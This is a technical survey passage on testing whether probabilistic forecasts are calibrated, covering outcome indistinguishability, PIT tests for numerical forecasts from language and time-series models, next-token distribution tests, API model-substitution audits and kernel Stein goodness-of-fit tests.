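Dwork and colleagues' notion of outcome indistinguishability is a weaker goal. We pair an input with either its real outcome or an artificial one drawn from the model's predictive distribution. A distinguisher is a procedure that takes such a pair, perhaps along with the model's prediction, and outputs 0 or 1. A model is outcome indistinguishable for a given family of distinguishers if every distinguisher in the family outputs 1 about equally often for real and artificial outcomes.

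A distinguisher for the coins might output 1 if the coin weighs more than five grams and lands heads. Whether the coins are fair or fixed, it should output 1 about as often on real tosses as on artificial ones. A distinguisher that contained the mint's complete records could output 1 whenever the result matched them. With fixed coins, it would output 1 on all real tosses but only half of the artificial ones. This distinguisher can therefore detect the model's error, but it is not in any family of short programs if the mint's choices follow no short rule.

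One outcome per input is enough to test this property because the auditor can estimate the average of each distinguisher's answers. With about 14,000 outcomes, an auditor can estimate the gap between real and artificial frequencies to within 5 percentage points for a million distinguishers at once, with 95% confidence. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, with a Bonferroni correction. The required sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of distinguishers.

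For yes-or-no outcomes, Dwork and colleagues show that indistinguishability is essentially equivalent to multicalibration when the distinguishers see the model's prediction for the input. If a model passes, no distinguisher in the tested family can tell its probabilities from the real ones. The probabilities may still be wrong for individual inputs, and an auditor with a larger family of distinguishers might reject the model.

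### Inputs that repeat

Repeated inputs weaken the impossibility result if each repeat has its own independently drawn outcome. If the auditor tosses each of ten coins 1,000 times, a standard 90% confidence interval for each coin's chance of heads extends at most about 0.03 on either side of the observed share of heads.

Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, study how the number of distinct inputs affects confidence intervals for the mean outcome at an input that are valid for every data distribution. They define the effective support size, M, as the number of inputs needed to make up most of the probability. With n observations, the intervals can shrink towards zero length only if M is much smaller than n². The shortest achievable length then scales as M^(1/4)/n^(1/2).

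With n = 10,000 outcomes, the formula gives about 0.3 for a million equally likely inputs and 0.1 for 10,000 inputs, ignoring constant factors. Intervals can therefore be informative even when M is larger than n and the auditor has never seen most of the inputs. The auditor can estimate the typical size of the model's errors from the few repeated inputs, and Lee and Barber's method puts an interval of that size around the model's prediction at every input. The method does not identify which inputs the model gets wrong.

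Grouping different inputs doesn't replace observing several outcomes for the same input. An auditor can sort a billion prompts into 100 topics and accurately estimate the average outcome for each topic, but that average can be the same whether each prompt's outcome is random or fixed.

### Randomised forecasters

Proposition 1 applies only to deterministic models. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose a model that draws a random number r uniformly between 0 and 1 and issues a forecast that depends on both x and r. They call the model individually calibrated if, at each x, the PIT value is uniformly distributed when r and the outcome are both drawn at random.

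With one observed outcome per input, an auditor can check whether the outcome's PIT value is close to r, the uniform random number the forecaster uses. If it is close for nearly every combination of input, outcome and r, then the PIT values at most inputs are also close to uniform. The check works even if the outcome at each input is fixed, because the randomness comes from the forecaster.

A useless forecaster can also satisfy the condition. Suppose that when r = 0.84, it predicts tomorrow's temperature using a normal distribution with a mean of −994 °C and a standard deviation of 1,000 °C. Every temperature between −50 and 50 °C then has a PIT value between 0.83 and 0.85. If the forecaster shifts the mean to keep the PIT value close to each r, it is almost perfectly calibrated at every input without using the input.

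Zhao and colleagues therefore also train their models to assign high probability density to the observed outcomes. In an experiment on predicting crime rates in US communities, giving more weight to the calibration condition almost always improved calibration in the worst-calibrated groups but made the forecasts less sharp. They acknowledge that the method works best when the input almost determines the outcome, because otherwise the forecasts must be very wide.

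Liu and colleagues criticise the training method because a flexible model can satisfy both goals by memorising the data when every input appears once. The model places a narrow distribution near each observed outcome, shifted so that the PIT value equals r. This is a serious problem for training, but an auditor would detect it by checking the condition on new data.

The guarantee can still help an institution that makes many decisions. Suppose a bank approves an applicant only if the forecast gives at most a 25% chance that their credit score is below the required level. If the forecaster is individually calibrated, any unqualified applicant has at most a 25% chance of being approved, even if applicants know the bank's model and only those likely to benefit from its errors apply. In a simulation, such forecasters served the bank better than ordinary ones when applicants behaved strategically,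 but worse when they applied at random.

An applicant who receives one forecast gets a much weaker guarantee than input-level calibration. The forecast may be far too high or far too low depending on r, and the guarantee is only that these errors balance over repeated draws of r. Averaging many forecasts for the same applicant doesn't help, because it removes the randomness the guarantee depends on.

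## Auditing numerical forecasts from language and time-series models

The PIT works best when a model predicts a number that testers can later observe, such as next month's petrol price, because the outcome has one value and nobody has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. Time-series models usually supply a predictive distribution directly. But a language model produces text, so the tester first has to extract a distribution from it, and every way of doing this can add errors.

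### Extracting a distribution from a language model

The tester can ask a model for quantiles. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked models for the lower bound, median and upper bound of a 90% interval. If the interval is central, these three numbers are the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The tester can count the outcomes in each of the four ranges that these quantiles separate, but would have to guess the rest of the distribution to make a ten-bin PIT histogram.

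Some stated numbers are wrong for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. *LEAP* (2026), a forecasting method that combines many estimates from a language model, discards extreme answers as probable mistakes, such as a wrong unit or a memorized old value. In a PIT test, an answer in thousands instead of millions looks like extreme overconfidence.

Coverage also depends on the prompt. When Qin and Andriushchenko stopped specifying the 90% level, coverage of GPT-5.4's intervals fell from 75% to 68%. Forecasts can also change between runs. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) asked models for the probability that cancer trials would be completed. Repeated runs typically moved a forecast by about 2 percentage points, but DeepSeek's forecasts jumped between 0% and 100% on 21% of the trials tested. The tester therefore has to fix the prompt in advance and decide whether "the forecast"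 is one reply or an average of several.

Another approach calculates the probability of a forecast from the probabilities of its digit tokens. *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (2023) treats each digit as a choice among ever narrower ranges, so multiplying the digits' probabilities gives the probability of a range. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a first digit of 1, and then 0.5 to a second digit of 2. The product, 0.3, covers every number that starts with 12, including 120 and 1,200. *LLM Processes* (2024) therefore also multiplies by the probability that the number ends there. If that is 0.8, the number 12 gets a probability of 0.24. This only approximates the probability of a value between 12 and 13, since the model could also have written 12.4.

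The method works best when each digit is a separate token, but GPT-3, for example, split 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630. The method also requires access to the token probabilities. According to *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), most providers reveal these only for the most likely tokens, so the tester may see little of the distribution's tails.

The third option is to sample many answers. As with weather simulations, intervals taken directly from the draws are too narrow even for a perfect model. With 20 draws, a common formula puts the ends of a 90% interval close to the second-lowest and second-highest draws, and the outcome falls between those two draws only 81% of the time. Sampling error also affects scores. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) computed the CRPS from 10 draws per forecast. With the usual formula, that makes a perfect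 forecaster's average CRPS 10% too high.

Using the outcome's rank among the draws avoids the problem with intervals. *Calibrated Predictive Distributions from Sample-Based Generators* (Wang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that handles ties, which are common when a model outputs round numbers. If 3 of 20 draws are below the outcome and 2 equal it, the PIT value is a random number between 3/21 and 6/21.

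An audit's result can depend on the method used. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked small commercial models to estimate quantities, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania, as powers of ten. For GPT-4o-mini, they also collected the most probable integers until their token probabilities added up to the target level.

| Target level | Coverage of stated intervals | Coverage using token probabilities |
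|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The stated intervals contained the answer about equally often, whatever confidence level the prompt specified. At the 99% level, they missed about 36% of the time instead of 1%. The token probabilities came much closer to the specified coverage but still fell short.

### Predicting the distribution from hidden states

Sampling is slow because the model generates every number digit by digit. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) tried to avoid this in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*. For each series of numbers, they recorded the internal activations of the language model Llama-2-7B just before it would have written the next number. They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict seven quantiles of the model's answers from these activations, using 100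 sampled answers per series as training data.

On artificial series, the probe's 90% intervals contained about 91% of the model's sampled answers. On real series from datasets that also appeared in the probe's training data, they contained 88.5%. Coverage fell to 82.1% on datasets absent from that training data, and to 67.7% when the probe had trained only on artificial series.

All these figures measure agreement between the probe and the language model, not whether Llama's forecasts were right. Piskorz and colleagues also compared point forecasts with the true next values, and the probe's errors were about as large as the model's. An auditor could use such a probe to get PIT values with little computation, but would then be testing the probe and the model together. If the test rejected, the auditor would need samples from the model to find out which one caused the rejection.

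### Time-series foundation models

A time-series foundation model trains on many kinds of series and can then forecast a new one without further training. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared five such models with two baselines, the classical statistical model ARIMA and the neural network N-BEATS, on six datasets ranging from heart rates measured every second to monthly patent counts. They computed the share of outcomes at or below each predicted quantile, from 10% to 90%, and averaged the absolute differences between these shares and the quantiles' stated levels.

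This calibration error was close to or below 0.05 for the foundation models on every dataset except patents, where all the models did badly. The baselines generally had larger errors and forecasts that were too wide. Adler and colleagues conclude that the foundation models are well calibrated, but 0.05 is not a small error. A forecaster whose predicted standard deviation is 25% too small has an error of 0.045, and its 80% intervals cover only 66% of outcomes. The foundation models' errors had no consistent direction, so their forecasts were not all too narrow.

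*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested 14 models on 55 dataset configurations and computed the same error in three ways. It first pooled all forecasts, then separated them by the number of steps ahead, and then also grouped them by the value of the predicted quantile.

| Model | Form of the forecast | Pooled | By steps ahead | Also by predicted value |
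|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | Quantiles | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.116 |
| Moirai-MoE-Base | Density formula | 0.053 | 0.083 | 0.120 |
| TabPFN-TS | Probabilities of bins | 0.063 | 0.087 | 0.120 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | Probabilities of bins | 0.102 | 0.124 | 0.149 |
| Sundial-Base | Samples | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.196 |

Adler and colleagues also tested TiRex, and its pooled error is again about 0.05. The two studies therefore differ more in how strictly they test a model than in their data. Some of the increase across the columns is noise, because smaller groups produce larger gaps by chance. For TiRex, this noise accounts for about half of the increase between the last two columns.

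Pooling hid some large errors. When Moirai-Small predicted pollution peaks in one dataset, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. Opposite errors at low predicted values cancelled these out in the average.

The worst results came from models that output samples or bin probabilities, with Sundial's 80% intervals covering only 40% of outcomes. But Sundial is the only sampling model in the study, and TabPFN-TS did much better than Chronos-T5 even though both output bin probabilities. Adler and colleagues better isolated the effect of the output format by training several output layers on the same underlying models. Quantiles, a Student's t distribution and a mixture of distributions did about equally well, while normal distributions were too wide.

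Prediction intervals can become too narrow when a model forecasts far ahead by predicting a block of values, inserting its own medians as if they were observations, and then predicting the next block. Suppose a series moves each day by a random step with a standard deviation of 1, and a model predicts one day at a time in this way. Its 80% interval for the second day is as narrow as for the first, and covers only 64% of outcomes. By the tenth day, coverage is 31%. *TinyCast* (2026) gives this explanation for why its own 80% intervals covered only 68% of outcomes on a standard benchmark. Adler and colleagues found that continuing many randomly drawn paths instead gives better calibration but takes more computation.

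Recalibration corrects only part of the error. The 2026 study adjusted each model's quantile levels using the earliest 20% of forecasts. On later forecasts, the pooled error fell by 37%, but the error measured separately by steps ahead fell by only 19%. A single adjustment moves all the forecasts in the same direction. If 80% intervals cover 90% of outcomes one day ahead and 70% ten days ahead, widening them to correct the ten-day forecasts makes the one-day forecasts worse.

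### Stated intervals from language models

In the most relevant recent test, Qin and Andriushchenko asked eleven models 1,000 numerical questions generated from news articles and let them search an archive of older news before answering. The models' 90% intervals covered between 61.5% (DeepSeek v3.2) and 79.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the answers. If the questions were independent, even the best result would be more than 11 standard errors below 90%. They also asked three models for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals. Coverage was too low at every level, and the shortfall grew as the requested level rose.

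Other tasks gave worse results. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), 95% intervals achieved at most 44% coverage across all combinations of model and reasoning effort, and they typically needed to be two to five times as wide to reach 95% coverage. In *CausalDS* (2026), AI agents analysed data and gave 95% intervals for the size of an effect. GPT-6 Astra's intervals contained the true effect 46% of the time, although each run included at most 34 such tasks per exam.

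More reasoning does not reliably help. In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, it raised the coverage of Claude Opus 4.5 from 65% to 73% but made no consistent difference for GPT-5.1. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* found no overall trend. Widening every interval by the same factor is also a crude remedy if a model's confidence does not indicate which of its estimates are poor. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak relationship between confidence and accuracy in six leading models.

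The forecasting platform Metaculus includes numerical questions in its tournaments for AI systems. One question in *FutureEval Spring Results* was about the average US petrol price in April 2026, which turned out to be $4.103 per gallon. Such questions would suit a PIT test, but most of the published evidence on calibration concerns other formats. For example, *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that recalibration improved scores on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, but those scores do not measure how often numerical intervals contain the outcome.

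### Outcomes in the training data

Waiting for new outcomes takes months, so testers often use questions whose answers are already known. The model's training text may then describe the outcome. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model partial leakage as moving the forecast part of the way towards the outcome. Moving it halfway removes 75% of the squared error, so even partial leakage can greatly improve a score.

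Leakage can also make an overconfident model pass a PIT test. Suppose that, without leakage, outcomes are normally distributed around the model's predictions with a standard deviation of 1, but the model predicts a normal distribution with a standard deviation of only 0.6. Its 90% intervals then cover about 68% of outcomes. If leakage moves every prediction 40% of the way to the outcome, the remaining errors have a standard deviation of 0.6, which matches the model's predicted spread, so the PIT values are uniform. On questions about the future, coverage would drop back to about 68%.

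A common check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie applied a similar comparison to five leading models, using only questions that were resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, because the models' knowledge was fresher for those. They prove that scores alone can't distinguish this effect from leakage. An auditor also needs information such as a reliable cutoff date at which to look for a sudden jump in the score, or a comparable model that can't have seen the answers.

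Published cutoffs are only approximate. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff or using the model's release date instead. They also warn that search tools can leak later information. A search limited to the period before October 2024 returned a page that mentioned the winner of that month's Nobel Peace Prize. Qin and Andriushchenko replaced live search with a fixed archive that ended in August 2025, and used questions that resolved from September onwards. Any remaining leakage would probably have raised coverage, so it is unlikely to explain the low figures.

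### Which questions enter the test

Suppose a perfect forecaster predicts when each of many treaties will take effect, and for each one gives equal probability to all times within the next 24 months. If the tester checks after a year and keeps only the resolved questions, every PIT value will be below 0.5, and the forecaster will look badly biased. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of selection in two sets of yes-or-no questions, where at least 3.8% and 10% of the questions were included only because they had resolved early. If a model has the information that a test is retrospective, it can infer the answers to such questions from their inclusion.

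Journalists are more likely to report a surprising figure than an expected one, so questions written from news articles would similarly lower even a perfect forecaster's coverage. This may explain part of the shortfall in Qin and Andriushchenko's test, but it can't explain the result for estimation questions like the one about pennies, which came from a school science competition.

Easy questions have the opposite effect. One of Qin and Andriushchenko's example questions is how much annual climate finance developed nations have agreed to provide by 2035. The answer, $300 billion, had been public since November 2024. Across all their models, coverage was about 86% when a model searched once before answering and 65% when it searched five times, probably because models searched more on hard questions. If a developer widened the intervals until overall coverage reached 90%, coverage could still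 be, say, 97% on the easier half of the questions and 83% on the harder half.

Qin and Andriushchenko also sort questions by the size of the true answer and find much lower coverage when the answer is large. Even a perfect forecaster could do badly when questions are sorted by their true answers, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. Sorting by the model's predicted median would avoid this problem.

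### Many questions about one event

A single election or oil shock can decide dozens of questions. Even if every forecast is correct, the misses then arrive together, and the number of questions overstates the evidence. If each event affects m questions, and ρ is the correlation between two questions from the same event in whether the interval contains the outcome, the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

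The table applies this to 1,000 questions about 50 events, with 20 questions each, and a model whose true coverage is 90%.

| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | Standard error of coverage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 513 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 208 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 50 | 4.2 |

A tester who assumes independence would reject a model at the 5% level whenever its coverage is more than about 1.9 percentage points from 90%. With ρ = 0.2, the tester would reject this perfectly calibrated model about 37% of the time.

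Adding questions about the same events soon stops helping, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of events divided by ρ. The same limit applies to time series. One of Adler and colleagues' datasets has 4,110 forecasts from only five crime series. If the correlation ρ within each series were 0.05, these would be worth about 98 independent forecasts.

The tester can instead estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole events, as Zhang and Stadie do with clusters of questions. This works poorly when there are few events, so a report on coverage should state how many there were.

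### What a pass justifies

Suppose an auditor fixes the model, prompt and extraction method, then asks 1,000 questions about 50 future events. The 90% intervals cover 90% of the outcomes, and ρ is about 0.2. Average coverage on questions like these is then probably between 86% and 94%. This would justify using the intervals for many similar decisions at once, such as how much of each product a large shop should order, but not relying on a single interval for an important decision or assuming the same coverage for harder questions or longer horizons.

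The auditor should also report a proper score, since intervals with similar coverage can differ greatly in usefulness. In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 both covered about 75% of answers, but GPT-5.1 did clearly better on a score that penalizes both wide intervals and misses.

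## Testing next-token distributions on text

Numerical questions with known answers are scarce, but a single document can supply thousands of outcomes for testing a language model's next-token distributions, one for each token. The model predicts each token from the real text before it, so the results apply to human-written contexts and may not hold when the model continues its own text.

### Rosenblatt's transform for a text

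To apply Rosenblatt's transform to text, the tester numbers the tokens in the vocabulary and computes a randomised PIT value at every position, using the model's distribution given the earlier tokens:

zᵢ = P(a token numbered below xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) + uᵢ · P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token of the text and uᵢ is a new random number between 0 and 1. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 at the start of a text. If the first token is token 2, its PIT value is a random number between 0.2 and 0.7. After token 2, the model might give the three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the second token is token 1, its PIT value is a random number between 0 and 0.6.

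If the model generated the text, the PIT values are uniform and independent, by the same result that Diebold and colleagues used for stock returns.

Conversely, if the whole sequence of PIT values is uniform and independent, the text has exactly the distribution that the model predicts, because anyone with the model can recover the text from the values. For example, a first value between 0.2 and 0.7 means that the first token was token 2, which determines the next distribution, and so on. The tester loses information only when reducing a long sequence of values to a histogram and a few checks for independence.

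### The test by Rammal, Zhou and Diggavi

Rammal, Zhou and Diggavi (2024), in *Reframing Data Value for Large Language Models Through the Lens of Plausibility*, used the transform to estimate what a dataset is worth to the owner of a language model. They reasoned that text the model could plausibly have generated itself is worth little. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute the randomised PIT value of every token, with the tokens in the order of their numbers in the vocabulary.
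2. Estimate the Kullback-Leibler divergence of these values from the uniform distribution. For a histogram, this is the sum over bins of the share of values in the bin times the logarithm of the bin's height, where a flat histogram has height 1 everywhere.
3. If the divergence is above 0.05, report it as the value of the text.
4. Otherwise, test whether the PIT values are independent. If they pass, report the divergence, and if they fail, report a fixed value of 0.1.

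The maximum-of-t test, one of the independence tests, divides the PIT values into groups of t consecutive values and keeps the largest in each group. If the values are uniform and independent, the largest is at most x with probability xᵗ, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the maxima with this distribution. With t = 2, for example, both values should be at or below 0.5 in about a quarter of the pairs.

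Rammal and colleagues considered measuring how well the model compresses the text, which amounts to using its log loss. But log loss includes the text's unknown entropy, whereas a perfect model's PIT values have a divergence of zero. They also considered testing the model's probabilities in each context directly, but the number of tokens required grows with the number of possible contexts, which is extremely large.

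### The LLaMA2-7B experiment

Rammal and colleagues applied the method to LLaMA2-7B, a small open model from 2023, with up to 512 tokens of context. For human text, they used articles written after the model's release, so the model could not have memorised them.

| Text | Average length | Divergence from uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own text, top-p sampling | 1,000 | 0.009 |
| Model's own text, top-k sampling | 1,000 | 0.016 |
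| Model's own text, different temperature | 1,000 | 0.019 |
| Random characters | 7,739 | 0.173 |
| Random tokens | 2,499 | 0.262 |
| New human text | 5,620 | 0.335 |

The figures for the model's own text are close to what chance would produce. If the estimate used 20 bins, 1,000 exactly uniform values would give an average divergence of about 0.0095.

It would be a mistake to read the last row as the error of LLaMA2-7B's next-token predictions. The distribution that Rammal and colleagues gave to the test had a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9. This temperature sharpens the probabilities, and top-p sampling then keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens that reaches the stated total, here 90%, and gives every other token a probability of zero. (Systems usually apply the temperature first, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026).)

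Suppose the raw model gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and human writers use the tokens at exactly those rates. A temperature of 0.6 changes the probabilities to about 73%, 23% and 4%. The first two total 96%, so top-p sampling drops the third token, leaving 76%, 24% and 0%. Human text still contains the third token 10% of the time, and each time its PIT value is exactly 1. The divergence is about 0.10 with 20 bins and 0.19 with 100 bins, and it grows as the bins get narrower, even though the raw model's probabilities are exactly right.

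These settings suited Rammal and colleagues, who wanted to know whether the model would generate the text in normal use. A tester auditing the next-token distributions themselves should use a temperature of 1 and no truncation.

In the table, the PIT values for human text are also further from uniform than those for random tokens, even though LLaMA2-7B assigns human text a far higher probability. Nearly every random token has a probability of zero under the truncated distribution, so the true divergence is infinite, but the estimate is only 0.26. The divergence of pooled PIT values can therefore be a very poor measure of how far a model is from the process that produced a text.

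### Errors that depend on the context

Rammal and colleagues prove that their measure is exact in one case, when tokens are drawn independently from a fixed distribution and the model's predicted distribution never changes. The divergence of the PIT values from uniform then equals the divergence between the two token distributions, because converting a token to a PIT value and back loses no information.

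In real text, the model's next-token distribution and the true one both depend on the context. The divergence of the pooled PIT values from uniform is then only a lower bound on the model's average divergence from the true distribution across contexts. It can be zero even when the model is wrong in every context.

For example, suppose the next token is always "yes" or "no", and two contexts, A and B, are equally common. The model gives each answer 50% in both contexts, but "yes" actually follows 70% of the time in A and 30% in B. If "yes" is listed first, "yes" outcomes get PIT values from 0 to 0.5, and "no" outcomes get values from 0.5 to 1.

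| PIT values | Height from 0 to 0.5 | Height from 0.5 to 1 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context A | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.082 |
| Context B | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.082 |
| Pooled | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pooled, with "no" listed first in B | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.082 |

The pooled histogram stays flat no matter how many tokens it includes. Separate histograms for each context would show the error immediately, as group tests do for other models. An auditor can group documents by language or subject, and positions by the entropy of the model's prediction, but can't test every context separately because a long context almost never occurs twice.

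The independence test detects some of these errors. Suppose A means that the previous token was "yes" and B that it was "no", so the text repeats its last token 70% of the time. Both PIT values are then at or below 0.5 in 35% of pairs instead of 25%, and the maximum-of-t test with t = 2 would usually reject the model with 400 pairs. But if A and B depend instead on the token 50 positions earlier, any 50 consecutive PIT values are independent, and the test has no power for groups of up to 50 values. Such errors are plausible in real documents, where a word on the first page can affect which words are likely on the tenth.

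### Tokens have no natural order

Temperatures have a natural order, so a PIT histogram that slopes upwards means that the forecasts are too low. The order of a vocabulary depends on how the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, was built. An upward slope would mean only that tokens with high numbers are more common than predicted. Renumbering the tokens could change the histogram completely without changing the model's predictions.

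In the last row of the table, "no" is listed first in context B. This moves the surplus in B to the lower half, where it adds to the surplus in A, and the pooled divergence becomes 0.082, the model's full average error. The model and the text are the same as before, so the order of the tokens determines whether the test detects all of the error or none of it.

The test is valid for any token order chosen without looking at the outcome, and the order may differ between contexts. A sensible choice is to list the tokens from most to least probable according to the model. A PIT value at or below 0.9 then means, apart from the random tie-break at the boundary, that the observed token is in the model's top-p set for 90%. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023), in *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, checked whether such sets contain the next word as often as they should. They found that OPT, a family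 of open models, was overconfident, and the larger models tended to be somewhat worse calibrated.

This order makes the histogram interpretable again, since a surplus near 1 shows that improbable tokens occur more often than the model predicts. But errors in different contexts can still cancel. If the model gives its first choice a probability of 60% in both contexts, and that choice is right 70% of the time in A and 50% in B, the pooled histogram is flat.

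To find the order in the last row of the table, the auditor would need to know that the model errs in opposite directions in A and B. The auditor could learn this from a second language model, and would put first the tokens to which the second model gives a higher probability than the tested model does. But the auditor could then simply compare the two models' log losses. If the second model gives the correct probabilities of 70% and 30%, its average loss is 0.611, compared with 0.693 for the tested model. The difference is again 0.082, and with 500 tokens it would typically be almost five standard errors from zero.

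### The size of a deviation matters more than rejection

With a million tokens, the 5% threshold of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is √(ln(40)/2,000,000), or about 0.0014. A model reaches this threshold if 50.14% of its PIT values fall in the lower half of the range instead of 50%. If that is the model's only error, its divergence is about four millionths. The divergence in the two-context example is roughly 20,000 times as large, but the test can't detect that error when the tester lists "yes" first in both contexts.

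A rejection on this much text is therefore almost certain, so it provides almost no information. *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity* (2021) makes the same point about comparing a million texts generated by each of several models with a million from Wikipedia. Nearly every difference should be statistically significant in that comparison, "even when effect sizes are trivially small", so the paper concentrates on the size of the differences.

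For next-token distributions, an auditor can report the largest gap between the distribution of PIT values and the uniform distribution, both overall and within each group, and compare it with a tolerance set in advance. The auditor should estimate the uncertainty of the gap by resampling whole documents, because an imperfect model's errors may cluster within a document. If the model is exactly right, PIT values are independent even within a document.

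### Checking which model produced a text

Later work has mostly used these tests to check whether a text came from a particular model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) considers a customer who pays for an open model through an online service and suspects that the provider is running a cheaper version. The customer gets the predictive distribution from their own copy of the genuine model and treats the provider's reply as the observed outcome.

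The test orders whole replies by a score, which is the average logarithm of the ranks of a reply's tokens in the genuine model's predictions, where the most probable token has rank 1. The customer sends each of 100 prompts to the provider once and to the genuine model 100 times. For each prompt, the position of the provider's score among the 100 genuine scores, with ties broken at random, gives one PIT value. The customer then tests these values for uniformity.

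Zhu and colleagues varied the share of replies that came from a substitute model from 0 to 100% and averaged the test's power over that range. For substitutes compressed to 4 bits per parameter, the average power was 0.39 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.59 for Mistral-7B and 0.64 for Llama-3.2-3B. For 8-bit versions of the same models, it was 0.05, 0.05 and 0.13. The test rejects a genuine model about 5% of the time, so it rejected the 8-bit Gemma and Mistral substitutes about as often as it would the genuine models. Among commercial services, it rejected two providers' versions of Llama-3.2-3B in 96% and 99% of trials. It rejected the genuine models running on a different graphics card in only 6% to 9% of trials.

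The test also detected changes in temperature and top-p more often than two alternative methods. Rammal and colleagues, by contrast, consider it a strength that their measure stays low when these settings change. That low sensitivity is useful to a buyer of data who doesn't know how a text was generated, but it is a weakness in an audit.

Zhu and colleagues show that uniform ranks imply identical models, but their argument applies to one prompt at a time and requires every possible reply to have a different score. When ranks are pooled across prompts with one reply each, deviations on different prompts can cancel, as they can with single tokens.

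If the provider shares the random seed it used for sampling, the customer can avoid testing distributions. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method that uses the seed to reproduce almost exactly the tokens that the genuine model would have generated. The method separated 4-bit models from genuine ones nearly perfectly within 300 tokens. Human text isn't generated from a seed, so this method can't replace a calibration test on it.

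Watermark detectors also test for uniformity. A watermarking scheme uses a secret key to assign a number to each token and favours tokens with high numbers. In text without the watermark, the numbers are assumed to be uniform and independent of the past. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) uses this assumption to build a test that can run as tokens arrive. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) applies eight standard tests, including Kolmogorov-Smirnov. Because the uniform numbers come from the key, a rejection is evidence of a watermark but does not show whether the model is calibrated.

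### The kernel Stein test

Baum, Kanagawa and Gretton (2023), in *A Kernel Stein Test of Goodness of Fit for Sequential Models*, avoid the problem of token order by comparing each text with slightly edited versions of itself. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. For a text x and any function f that assigns a number to each text, the test computes

S(x) = Σ [p(y) / (p(x) + p(y))] × (f(y) − f(x))

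where the sum is over the edited versions y, and p is the probability that the model gives to a whole text. If the model generated the texts, S averages to zero. To see why, take any two texts x and y that differ by one edit. The model generates x with probability p(x), so this pair contributes p(x)p(y)/(p(x) + p(y)) × (f(y) − f(x)) to the average when the text is x. When the text is y, the contribution has the same size and the opposite sign.

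In the two-context example, let f be 1 for "yes" in context A and 0 otherwise, and let the only edit swap the answer. The model assigns both versions the same probability, so the fraction in the formula is always ½. "Yes" in A makes up 35% of the real data and contributes −½ each time, while "no" in A makes up 15% and contributes +½. The average is −0.10 instead of zero, whichever answer the tester lists first.

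The choice of f still matters. If f is 1 for "yes" in both contexts, the average is −0.10 in A and +0.10 in B, so the two cancel and the error is missed. The test therefore considers a large set of functions and takes the largest average. The set is determined by a kernel, which scores how similar two texts are. A kernel that does not distinguish A from B will miss the error, so choosing a kernel is much like choosing groups.

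In one experiment, the model was a random walk around a ring of eight symbols, moving one step left or right each time. The real process sometimes stayed in place, in at most one step out of 32. With 30 sequences, the Stein test detected this difference more often than a comparison with 100 sequences sampled from the model, and more often than a likelihood-ratio test constructed without knowledge of the true process.

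In a much smaller experiment with a language model, Baum and colleagues used GPT-2 to complete questions that began with "How are" and tested whether they could detect when questions that began with "Where is" were mixed in. With 50 questions, the Stein test again did better than comparing samples. GPT-2 generated both kinds of question, so the result is evidence that the test can tell two distributions apart, not that GPT-2 matches human text.

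The test can also miss large differences in sequence length. It never rejected the model when the real sequences followed the model's rules but were up to two and a half times as long on average. Baum and colleagues recommend testing the lengths separately.

The Stein test is also hard to use on text because it requires so much computation. A language model can compute all the probabilities needed for a PIT test in one pass through a document. For the Stein test, it must compute the probabilities of 16,000 edited documents if a 1,000-token document has 16 allowed replacements at each position. The test also compares every pair of documents, and a long document counts as only one observation.

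*Conditional Kernel Stein Discrepancy* (Matteucci and Kalinke, 2026) extends the approach to a model that predicts an outcome from an input, such as an answer from a prompt. The method needs only one outcome per input. Matteucci and Kalinke prove that, with a suitable kernel, their measure is zero exactly when the model is right for almost every input. The auditor can only estimate the measure, however, and as with Andrews's test, no single sample size is enough to detect every possible error, so the proof is consistent with the impossibility result.

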